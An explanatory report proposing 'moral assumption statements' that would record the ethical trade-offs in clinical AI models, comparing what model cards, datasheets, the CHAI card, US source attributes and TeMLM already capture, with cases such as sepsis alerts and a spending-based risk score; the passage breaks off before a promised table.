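# Moral assumption statements for clinical AI: recording and auditing the ethical trade-offs that model cards and datasheets leave out

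## What a moral assumption statement is and why one is proposed

A moral assumption statement is a proposed document that would accompany a clinical AI model, meaning software that learns from data and gives a prediction, classification or recommendation for use in patient care. In it, the model's makers would record the ethical trade-offs they built in, which are design choices that serve one interest or value to the detriment of another. For each trade-off, they would list the alternatives they rejected, their reasons, and who decided. The statement is proposed because two models can give opposite advice about the same patient, both defensible by a competent doctor, when the people behind them had different aims.

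*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) illustrates this with the case of a 60-year-old man who has lower back pain. One tool, shaped by a fee-for-service hospital, recommends a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan to rule out rare but serious conditions. The hospital is paid for each procedure, so the scan also brings in income. A second tool, tuned by an insurer, recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed recovery. Both recommendations are clinically defensible, and a doctor reading either one would have trouble seeing the financial interest behind it.

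Clinical evidence partly settles the matter in favour of waiting. *Medicare Savings From Conservative Management of Low Back Pain* reports that early imaging does not improve outcomes when the pain has no identifiable cause, and estimates that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would save $362 million a year if doctors managed all new cases conservatively. But the hospital's argument concerns the few patients who turn out to have something serious, and average outcomes for the other patients do not address it. Deciding how many needless scans are worth paying for to find one such patient requires a value judgement.

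The back pain case is invented, but a language model has produced the same kind of reversal in practice. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-year-old boy who is short, but not extremely so, and whose growth hormone level is low by the American cut-off but normal by the one many other countries use. They had GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, assess the case as his physician, as the insurance company and as his parents. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports the result of such a test. In the role of a specialist, the model recommended hormone treatment, and in the role of an insurer's representative, it gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing it. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the controversy over such a patient to the disputed cut-off, and at least as much to how each party weighs the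 risks and benefits. For example, the boy and his insurer might disagree about whether two extra centimetres are worth two years of daily injections.

Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who co-authored that paper, also led the NEJM AI paper. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that the NEJM AI paper came out of a project called Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) and proposes a label that would reveal the values in a tool.

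### From data to action

The simplest form of clinical AI is the clinical prediction model. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a person has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability of an outcome over some later period.

A hospital might use a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, labels each past patient's record as sepsis or not. This label is the target, which the model is trained to predict, and choosing it takes some judgement. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, point out that diagnosis codes, doctors' notes and treatment patterns each define sepsis differently and so produce different models.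 Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The finished model then computes a score for each new patient, often a probability. Somebody also has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the model raises an alert. The deployer, the hospital or clinic that uses the model, has to decide what a nurse should do when an alert arrives but the patient looks well.

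Such a model can err in two ways. A false alert is an alert for a patient without the condition, and a missed case is a patient who has the condition and for whom no alert comes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that the model flags 40 of them along with 160 of the other 950. Then:

- Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
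- Its false alert rate, the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, is 160 out of 950, or about 17%.
- Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

The last figure depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and false alert rate would raise about 175 alerts, and 8 of them would be correct. Real models can do worse than this invented one. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. At a large academic centre, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of about 33%, and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

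With a lower threshold on the invented ward, the model might flag 47 of the 50 patients with sepsis, but also 350 of the others. That is seven fewer missed cases and 190 more false alerts. Each false alert takes up nursing time, may expose a patient to unnecessary antibiotics, and makes staff a little more likely to ignore the next alert. Calculating this trade-off does not settle whether anyone should accept it. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* observes that developers of risk models often favour sensitivity because clinicians already tend to prefer the risk of overtreatment to the risk of undertreatment. A patient who fears overtreatment may not share that preference.

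### The four principles

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for conflicts of this sort. It consists of four principles, which *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) treats as the core of the field:

- autonomy, respecting a patient's right to decide
- beneficence, promoting the patient's welfare
- nonmaleficence, avoiding harm
- justice, distributing benefits and burdens fairly

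The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed the framework, which does not rank its four principles. Goldberg and colleagues describe a case in which the lack of a ranking matters. A young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia refuses nutritional supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Of the clinicians who considered the case, 47% stressed the duty to protect her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm.

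What the framework offers in place of a ranking is a procedure. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, describe its two steps and apply them to AI. Specification turns a broad principle into a rule for the case at hand, such as a ban on using ethnicity to distribute a resource. Balancing deals with the conflicts that remain, and anyone who overrides one value for the sake of another must meet six conditions:

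1. The justification for the favoured value is the stronger one.
2. Overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the purpose.
5. The decision-maker keeps the harmful effects to a minimum.
6. The decision-maker treats everyone affected impartially.

Sanderson and colleagues concede that two careful teams could work through all six and still disagree, since one may aim for the greatest total benefit and the other for the good of the worst-off. They add that AI development lacks medicine's common goals, long professional history and means of holding practitioners to account. This is a weakness in the framework as a guide to building models, but it strengthens the case for a written record. Because the principles don't dictate an answer, citing them isn't enough, and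 a hospital needs to know what the developer chose.

In the back pain case, the insurer could describe waiting as justice, since it saves shared money for other patients, or as nonmaleficence, since it spares the man a needless procedure. The hospital could describe the scan as beneficence, but its income from the scan falls under none of the four principles. A statement written only in terms of those principles could therefore leave out the interest that most shaped the tool.

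### Five choices in a depression model

In *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, Holm (2024) shows where such choices arise in a hypothetical algorithm that would help general practitioners diagnose major depressive disorder. The case for building one is obvious, since general practitioners fail to make the correct diagnosis about half the time. Holm identifies five decision points, each of which involves giving something up.

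The choice of problem comes before any data. A health service might want more accurate diagnosis, the same accuracy for less money, or a remedy for the underdiagnosis of men. There are ways to pursue each goal without an algorithm. Better training for general practitioners or feedback on their past diagnoses might improve accuracy, and teaching them about bias might help with male patients. If the service can't afford both an algorithm and training, the decision to build the algorithm implies a judgement that it is the better use of the money.

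The next trade-off, between total accuracy and parity between groups, arises when a team acquires data. Holm imagines a team that has a fixed budget and must pay more for records about men than for records about women. The team can buy equal numbers of each, or buy more records about women and get a larger dataset. The larger dataset may give higher accuracy overall, but the improvement goes to women. With the smaller one, the algorithm performs almost equally well for both sexes but less well on average.

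Fairness is the most technical of the five. Suppose depression is less common among men than among women in the population the algorithm will serve. A single threshold for everyone will tend to produce different error rates for the two groups. To equalise the error rates, the developer generally has to set different thresholds, say 0.4 for men and 0.5 for women. But then a man and a woman who both score 0.45 get different results, although the algorithm rates them equally likely to be depressed. Treating equal scores equally and spreading errors equally are both plausible ideas of fairness, but a developer ordinarily cannot do both. The conflict is mathematical, so more data or better engineering will not remove it, and the developer has to choose which unfairness to accept.

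Holm describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate algorithms are often too complex for a person to follow from input to output, whereas a doctor can see exactly how a formula with one or two variables reaches its result. Holm says only that the simpler model is "perhaps less accurate". If it is as accurate on the task, a developer who ships the opaque model gives up understanding without gaining accuracy. An entry on explainability should therefore give the measured difference in accuracy.

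The last choice is how to present the output. The algorithm could report a plain positive or negative, in which case whoever set the threshold has already made the decision. Showing the risk score instead leaves the doctor more room for judgement, but presumably loses some of the uniformity that made an algorithm attractive. Wording matters too. "This patient has a 30% risk" and "this patient belongs to a group in which 30 of every 100 have depression" rest on the same statistics, but the second makes it clearer that the figure describes a group, and that something particular to the patient could put the true risk well above or below it.

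Holm's argument establishes that these choices arise, but it cannot show how large their effects are because it uses an invented algorithm. The list of five is also incomplete. Holm mentions the choice of target only in passing and covers the threshold under fairness and presentation, though many clinical models would need separate entries for the target and the threshold.

### The parts of a statement

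Interview studies suggest that developers often make such choices without anyone recording them. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) found that when ethical principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, without asking stakeholders to make the final decision. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), many practitioners said their organisations had no formal documentation of fairness requirements and relied on meetings and word of mouth. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) reports that teams often record their assumptions informally and rarely revise the record after acting on one. These studies cover AI practitioners in general, and interviews are better at showing that a habit exists than at showing how common it is. Documentation alone may not fix the problem, since one data scientist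 in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* treated the safety reports that accompany language models as mere "terms and conditions".

No reporting standard is called a "moral assumption statement", and the term has no established use in the research literature. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care*, which consolidates the questions from existing standards, groups 29 of them under the heading "Statements", but these cover topics from licences and code sharing to fairness and ethics approval. The definition therefore has to be based on what similar proposals have in common.

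Several proposals aim to let people outside the development team see the values that went into a model, though they differ over whether to document decisions, people or behaviour. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls for the documentation of clinical models to cover unintended consequences and trade-offs between bias and performance. Sanderson and colleagues ask developers to justify and document every trade-off, for example by explaining how it meets the six conditions. For AI agents that take part in medical decisions, *Six Interventions* proposes structured profiles of patients' preferences and ethical reasoning that outsiders can audit. In *Introducing The Team Card*, Cordes proposes documenting the builders themselves, including their backgrounds and worldviews, because their unexamined assumptions can bias a model. The Values In the Model (VIM) label, proposed in the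 NEJM AI paper, would disclose what Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, calls a system's default clinical value orientation.

Each entry in a moral assumption statement covers one decision and has five parts. The right-hand column below contains an invented entry for the insurer's back pain tool.

| Part | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | A design decision that could have gone another way | At a first visit without warning signs, the tool recommends physical therapy and waiting |
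| The alternatives | The options that the team considered and rejected | Recommend a scan for everyone; show both options with their odds and leave the choice to patient and doctor |
| Who gains and who loses | The people or organisations on each side, and what is at stake for them | The insurer saves money and most patients avoid a needless scan; the few with a serious condition learn of it later |
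| The reason | Why the team accepted that cost | Early scans do not improve outcomes for most such patients; the insurer also wanted to reduce spending |
| Who decided | The person or body responsible, and who was consulted | The insurer's medical director; no patients took part |

A supplier would be most tempted to leave out the second half of the reason. The rest of the entry would still be true, but a hospital reading it would mistake a partly financial decision for a purely clinical one.

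An entry like this would accompany a model card and a datasheet. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, performance and limits, and a datasheet describes why and how a dataset was made and how others may use it. *AID-RT*, a documentation scheme for AI in radiotherapy, dates both formats to 2018.

### Trade-offs, technical limits and unintended bias

Entries should record ethical trade-offs, not every flaw in a model. Yu and colleagues use the equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to make the point that even a simple formula contains value judgements. Doctors rely on its result to stage kidney disease and to decide who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the calculation according to whether a patient was Black, to bring the estimate closer to measured kidney function. In 2020 major hospitals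 began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for transplants and partly because it treated race as biology. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race, as a balance between performance and equity. This was an ethical trade-off rather than a malfunction, because people disagreed about what the equation should be good at. *When Medical AI Works Well* (Gilbert, 2026) makes the broader point that a medical AI tool can have serious consequences even if it does what its makers intended.

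A technical limitation differs from an ethical trade-off because nobody gains from it. Models lose accuracy when the patients, equipment or diseases change after training, a problem known as dataset shift. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of models built before COVID-19, which performed unpredictably during the pandemic. The remedy is monitoring and retraining, and a warning about the problem belongs in the model card's section on limits.

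Unintended bias puts some patients at a disadvantage without anyone having chosen them. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, are an example. Abdelqader and colleagues cite research in which the devices missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses oximeter readings as an input can inherit the error, even if its developer is unaware of it.

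The three categories differ in what people knew and chose, so a flaw can move from one to another. A developer who learns of the oximeter problem but keeps the readings because dropping them would lower overall accuracy has made an ethical trade-off and should write an entry for it. The same applies to a hospital that knows its model has drifted and postpones retraining to save money. This gives developers an incentive not to look for such problems, since they can then truthfully describe all of them as unintended. The statement can partly address this by listing which groups and inputs the developer checked, so that a buyer can see what went unchecked.

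## What model cards, datasheets and clinical AI labels already record

A clinical model usually comes with documentation that may already contain parts of a moral assumption statement. Reading it first saves the writer of a statement from duplicating it and gives a buyer a list of questions for the supplier. The seven trade-offs to look for are the tool's goal, its target, the data, the threshold, how errors are divided between groups of patients, explainability, and the drawbacks the developer accepted in return for the benefits.

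For each ethical trade-off, the reader needs to find what the developer chose, which alternatives it rejected, why, and who decided. It helps to count an item as recorded only if the document states it explicitly. The company's name at the top of a document does not show who set the threshold, and a table of results for men and women does not show why anyone accepted the gap between them. Blank templates should be checked in the same way as completed ones, since suppliers rarely add information that a template has no field for.

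### The original model card

Model cards began as a response to errors that came to light too late. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems to use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. It has nine sections:

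1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact address.
2. Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and why the card reports on some of them and not others.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the thresholds, and the uncertainty in the figures.
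5. Evaluation data: the datasets used for testing, and why the developer picked them.
6. Training data: the same details where possible, or at least how the data divide between groups.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations such as older women.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, any bearing on health or safety, likely harms, steps taken to reduce them, and especially risky uses.
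9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

The section on metrics is the most useful one for finding trade-offs. Mitchell and colleagues say developers should state their thresholds there and answer the question "why were those decision thresholds chosen". For cards published as web pages, they suggest a slider that shows how the error rates change at other thresholds. They also recommend listing every type of error and stating which types the team prioritized, and why. In their surveillance example, the people watching mostly want to avoid missing anyone, while the people being watched mostly want to avoid false alarms. This is an ethical trade-off, but it isn't labelled as one, and a reader who looked only under "Ethical considerations" would not find it.

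The ethics section of a model card is mainly about harm. Developers should try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe, and they may add whether an outside board reviewed the model. No prompt covers what they gave up to reduce a harm. Mitchell and colleagues intend cards for models that have already passed a review weighing benefits against risks, so that review happens before anyone writes the card. A hospital therefore learns that the developer thought the model was worth releasing, but not how the developer reached that view.

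Their two sample cards show how much depends on the writer. The first, for a smile detector, gives the threshold as 0.5 and reports that all four error rates at that setting fall between 0.04 and 0.14. This partly justifies the threshold, but it doesn't mention anyone who would gain or lose from a different number. The second, for a tool that detects toxic comments online, records under ethical considerations that the model ignores a user's past comments to protect privacy. This is nearly a full entry in a moral assumption statement, since it contains the choice and the reason, and the reader can work out the rejected alternative. It omits only how much accuracy the tool lost and who decided that privacy was worth the loss.

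### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. Their seven sections follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation covers the purpose of the dataset, who created it and on whose behalf, and who paid.
- Composition covers what each record represents, whether the dataset is a sample of something larger, what label or target each record carries, and which groups of people appear in it.
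- Collection covers how and when the data came in, who gathered them and for what pay, whether the people described gave consent, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work.
- Preprocessing covers cleaning and labelling, and whether the creators kept the raw data.
- Uses covers past uses, uses to avoid, and anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment.
- Distribution covers licences and other restrictions.
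- Maintenance covers updates, corrections and how long the data will be kept.

A datasheet records choices about data well. If a sample does not represent the larger population, the creators have to explain why, so a team that bought more records about women because they were cheaper would have a place to say so. The datasheet covers the choice of target in less depth. The creators describe the label but need not say why they preferred it to another. Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. For a sepsis model trained on diagnosis codes, the dispute is over whether those codes capture sepsis.

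"Datasheets for Datasets" advises dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data. It opposes filling in datasheets automatically, because the main benefit to creators is that the questions may change their plans. Creators who first read the questions on the day of release miss that benefit.

### The CHAI applied model card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US body whose members include hospitals, technology companies and universities. Its draft card (CHAI, 2024) adapts the model card to tools in a particular clinical use. The card resembles a food label, with blocks called "Warnings" and "Trust Ingredients". CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has fields for the intended use and workflow, the patients, known risks, the clinical risk level, the type of model, the development data, approaches to reducing bias, and maintenance. It then has three columns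 for results on usefulness, fairness and safety.

Some of these fields are more helpful than anything in the 2018 card. The developer has to list the stakeholders it consulted, such as patients and clinicians, and state who funded the work and whether insurers reimburse use of the tool. In the back pain case, a doctor could have learned of a financial interest from the funding and reimbursement fields, although reimbursement for using a tool is different from income from the scans it recommends. Under the instructions for the fairness column, developers should also describe what they did not consider, and why.

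Two gaps in the template matter more for a moral assumption statement. It has no field for the threshold, and the instructions for its "Known biases or ethical considerations" field repeat those for out-of-scope uses, which are to describe situations where users should be cautious and to list risks and limitations. A supplier could follow these instructions fully without considering any ethical question.

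In November 2026, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still described the card as a draft, though it listed 36 organisations that support a public registry of completed cards. CHAI also reports that a guide for FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health records, now includes the card, so hospital systems could exchange its contents along with the data. In its revised instructions, CHAI (2024) recommends a new card whenever the intended use changes, a new risk appears, results shift significantly or the developer changes how it trains the model. It also advises hospitals to request an updated card every year.

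### The US source attributes

Source attributes are the information that a US federal rule requires about decision support tools in certified health records software. ONC (2024), the government office for health information technology, lists 31 of them for tools that learn from data, in nine groups: details and output, purpose, cautioned uses, development data, the process for ensuring fairness, external validation, performance measures, maintenance, and the update schedule.

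The list covers testing thoroughly, with separate items for validity and fairness on data from the original source, on outside data and in the hospital's own patients. But it does not prescribe a measure of either, and the supplier may state that outside or local results are unavailable. None of the 31 items records the threshold. One item is a "description of value that the intervention produces as an output", but "value" here means the number or category that the tool reports, not a moral value.

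ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* page explains that a records company must provide information only about tools it supplies as part of its certified product. If a hospital builds a model or buys one elsewhere, the software must still have fields for the information, but the records company doesn't have to fill them in, so a blank field doesn't necessarily mean that a supplier is hiding something.

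The public sees less than the hospital does. Companies must publish a summary of how they manage risk, but according to ONC the summary need not explain how they selected individual input or output variables, which developers regard as intellectual property. Companies can therefore keep their choice of target out of public view. However, the software must let authorised users add their own attributes, so a hospital could create fields for thresholds and rejected alternatives without a change in the rule.

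### TeMLM

*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes three linked documents for language models that process clinical text: the TeMLM card, a datasheet and a provenance log. The card has seven sections: overview, clinical use, training data, evaluation, limitations, governance, and ethics and safety. The provenance log records each step from extracting the notes to releasing the model.

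TeMLM is strongest in documenting how the target label was defined. Many labels for clinical text come from billing codes or rules of thumb rather than a doctor's reading of the note. For these labels, Imanov and colleagues want a rationale and a plan for testing how results would change under other definitions. This covers the choice, the alternatives and the reason. The provenance log also links each processing step to an accountable person or automated service, so a reader could find out who or what ran the labelling, though perhaps not who chose the definition.

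The card's section on clinical use mentions "decision boundaries", which seems to mean the clinical decisions a model may inform, not the model's threshold. The ethics section covers bias, privacy risks and ways of reducing harm.

Imanov and colleagues also score completeness so that a team can track it, and suggest blocking a release if the score drops. The score can show that a field contains text, but not whether the text answers the question. Their demonstration uses 498,000 artificial notes, which are suitable for testing the paperwork. But it involves no real patients or hospitals whose interests could conflict, so it doesn't show how a team would document a contested choice.

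### Where the fields run out

The table below applies the strict marking rule to the blank forms. "Choice", "alternatives" and "reason" mean a field or instruction covers that part of the trade-off. "Output only" means developers describe the model's output but not its training label.

| Trade-off | Model card | Datasheet | CHAI card | Source attributes | TeMLM card and datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
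| Goal | Choice, reason | Choice, reason (for the dataset) | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| Target | Nothing | Choice | Output only | Output only | Choice, alternatives, reason (for derived labels) |
| Data | Choice, reason | Choice, reason | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| Threshold | Choice, reason; alternatives if there is a slider | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Errors between groups | Choice | Nothing | Choice | Choice | Results only |
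| Explainability | Choice (type of model) | Nothing | Choice (type of model) | Nothing | Choice (type of model) |
| Cost against benefit | Harms only | Harms only | Both listed, not weighed | Both listed, not weighed | Harms only |

Nothing in the table records who made the decision. CHAI's list of stakeholders comes closest, but a stakeholder can be consulted without having the final say. The Team Card that Cordes proposes would describe the people who built a model, but not which of them set the threshold. Alternatives appear only twice in the table.

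The forms a US hospital is most likely to receive have fewer questions about developers' reasons than the two documents from 2018. CHAI asks developers to justify their tests, and both its form and the source attributes cover the method for making a tool fair. Neither has a place to explain why the developer chose one goal, dataset or balance of errors over another.

### Reading a completed card

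CHAI's documentation includes a completed example card for a tool made by Aidoc, which has a representative on the group that wrote the card. The tool examines CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull and notifies radiologists of suspected cases so they can read those scans first. CHAI presents the card as an illustration that is still under review and does not endorse the product. The card is still useful for practice because it is longer and more careful than many.

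| Trade-off | What the card contains | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Faster reading of scans with suspected bleeds | Other goals that Aidoc considered, and who chose this one |
| Target | A yes-or-no prediction, trained on manually labelled scans | What counted as a bleed, and how the labellers settled doubtful cases |
| Data | More than 10,000 scans from varied US sites | Why these sites; their names are confidential |
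| Threshold | Nothing | The setting, the other settings that Aidoc tried, the reason and the decider |
| Errors between groups | No significant difference by age, gender or location; race unavailable | Whether Aidoc tried to obtain data on race |
| Explainability | A deep neural network; a preview image without markings | Whether marking the suspected bleed was an option |
| Cost against benefit | Clinical risk "low"; errors may cost radiologists time | The cost to a patient whose bleed the tool misses |

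Aidoc tested the tool on 220 scans and reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83%, which is the share of scans without a bleed that the tool correctly did not flag. The tool missed 4 of the 104 scans with a bleed and raised false alerts on 6 of the 116 without. At a different threshold, it might have missed two bleeds and raised fifteen false alerts, or missed fifteen and raised two. Somebody presumably compared such options, but the card doesn't record the comparison.

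The fairness finding is also weak because there were only ten errors in total. A study this small could easily miss a real difference between two groups of patients, so "no significant difference" does not show that the groups fare equally well.

Nearly half the scans in the test showed a bleed, and about 94% of the alerts were correct. In a hospital where only 5% of scans show one, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce roughly one false alert for every correct one. The card lists positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, among the study's measures but does not give the figure. A buyer has to use the hospital's own numbers to calculate how often false alerts will interrupt its radiologists.

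The card for Aidoc's triage tool lists "None" under "Known biases or ethical considerations". But when the tool moves flagged patients to the front of the queue, everyone else waits a little longer, including patients whose bleeds it missed. The card describes a missed case only as something that might take up a radiologist's time. An entry weighing harms against benefits would contain Aidoc's case for accepting the delay. Aidoc could reasonably argue that the benefit to flagged patients outweighs it, since notification took 34 seconds on average, compared with 268 for an earlier device, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

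### What developers write in practice

Broader research on model cards has found similar gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) analysed 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten model cards. It identified 43 ethical requirements that documentation could meet. The original model card template covers 20 of them. Five cards that earlier studies had praised cover 13 between them, and five cards for popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, cover 11.

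The cards mostly describe what a model can do. All ten cover the quality of the data, training or results. None discusses explainability or the user's autonomy, and they contain little on fairness beyond brief notes about possible bias. One of the 43 requirements is to explain trade-offs between competing design goals, such as accuracy and fairness. It appears in six of the guidelines and in FactSheets, a documentation framework from IBM, but in none of the cards. Puhlfürß and colleagues write that model cards "never" discuss such trade-offs. That is true of their sample, but the toxic comment card from 2018 shows that the existing format allows it.

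They suggest that developers may see cards as marketing, and that the original template may be partly responsible because it left ethical considerations vague and put them near the end. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) provides some evidence for the first explanation. It analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads. Developers who want more downloads therefore have a reason to publish a card, but little reason to list the model's trade-offs in it.

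These findings may not apply to clinical AI, because the ten cards describe general models, such as speech recognisers and chatbots, and none was written for a hospital. Medical suppliers may disclose more because they face regulators and procurement teams. The Aidoc card covers testing and monitoring in much more detail than a typical card, but it has the same gap on trade-offs.

For health care specifically, the most recent evidence is about the questions that developers face, not their answers. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* covers standards published between 2016 and April 2026. The reviewers found 25 and merged their contents into 134 questions in seven groups:

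| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Functional validation (tests in clinical use) | 30 |
| Statements | 29 |
| Data collection and processing | 25 |
| Operation and monitoring | 18 |
| Technical validation | 14 |
| Model development | 13 |
| Problem identification | 5 |

The choice of goal belongs under problem identification, which nearly all the standards touch on but which has the fewest questions. Ten of the 25 standards cover results for patient subgroups, and six cover bias assessment. According to the reviewers, only FactSheets and STARD-AI (a standard for diagnostic accuracy studies) include a question about decision thresholds.

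That count should be at least three, because the original model card is among the 25 standards and its one-page summary lists "decision thresholds" as a prompt. The slip is small, but it illustrates the problem with scattering ethical choices among technical fields. If researchers comparing standards question by question could overlook the prompt, a hospital's purchasing team could easily overlook the answer.

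### Extending the card instead

Model cards already have fields for thresholds and ethical considerations, so a developer could fairly object that nobody needs a new document. The objection largely holds for thresholds. Suppose the maker of a sepsis model wrote: "We set the threshold at 0.3. At 0.2 the model would have caught three more patients a month, but nurses told us they could not respond to twice as many alerts." This would fit in the metrics section of the 2018 model card, and only the name of whoever chose the threshold would be missing.

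But this holds only for developers who use the original card and fill it in that thoroughly. The CHAI card and the source attributes do not include the question. Even on the original card, a developer can complete the field by writing "0.5, the default".

The field for ethical considerations is a weaker defence. In principle it could record any trade-off, but its question is so open that "None" looks like a complete answer. Gebru and colleagues ran into this problem while developing the datasheet. Their early version had a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", which they deleted after working with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid such questions when they were grouped together. Gebru and colleagues therefore moved each question to the relevant stage of the work, reworded questions that invited a yes or no, and replaced some requests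 for legal judgements with requests for facts.

This observation was informal and included no counts, and the teams weren't building medical tools. But it is one of the few accounts of what happens when developers are given a page of ethics questions. It is evidence against adding an ethics section at the end of a model card, and at least as strong evidence against a separate moral assumption statement, which consists only of ethics questions.

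Earlier work supports extending existing documentation. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concluded that datasheets already contained some of the information needed to document security risks and required only a few more questions. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes reorganising ethical considerations around trustworthiness and risk management, and Puhlfürß and colleagues want a finer structure within the card. Gebru and colleagues add that teams will probably document their work only if the task fits into what they already do.

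An extended card would therefore work as well as a separate statement for most of a developer's choices, provided the new questions appear beside the choices they concern. Three questions about each choice would be enough: which alternatives the developer considered and who would have gained or lost under them, why the developer chose this option, and who approved it. All three require factual answers, and "None" would be an implausible reply to any of them.

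A separate statement still has advantages when the hospital makes the trade-off itself, for example by lowering the threshold on its own wards, because the developer's card describes the model as shipped. Hospitals can edit the source attributes in their records software, but the supplier is not responsible for what they enter. A separate statement also has advantages when the readers are patients or the public, because the rule on source attributes guarantees access only to "a limited set of identified users". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* also notes a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model.

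A team can also use both forms, answering the three questions in the card as it makes each decision and later copying the answers into a single statement for readers who would not know which technical field to check. For the Aidoc tool, the answers about the threshold might take three lines beside the sensitivity figure: the chosen setting, the missed cases and false alerts at the settings the company rejected, and the name of whoever made the choice.

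## Recording the choice of goal, target and data

The entry about the target should be written first, because most other figures in a model's documentation depend on it. Sensitivity, false alert rate and comparisons between groups all measure agreement with the target. If the target is a poor stand-in for what the hospital cares about, a model can do well on all of these measures and still direct help to the wrong patients. Moving the threshold won't correct this, because a lower threshold includes more patients but the model still ranks them by the same target.

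Four questions bring the choice out if the team takes them in order:

1. What outcome matters? The answer should describe something that happens to patients, not name a column in a database.
2. What did the team measure in its place?
3. Over what period did the team measure it?
4. For whom do the outcome and the measure come apart?

The last question takes the most work to answer because it requires data on both the outcome itself and the target for each group of patients.

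### Health spending in place of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

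The model behind the score used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The study took place at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They compared the scores with each patient's later spending and medical records of diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.

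The score looked fair when judged by spending but not when judged by illness. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

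Both results hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' biases. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will rate patients who get too little care as healthier than they are.

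To find out how much this affected selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A developer could not expect a new target to achieve that much, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the model had made its prediction. A separate experiment gives a more realistic estimate, because Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data and changed only the target. The table shows which patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

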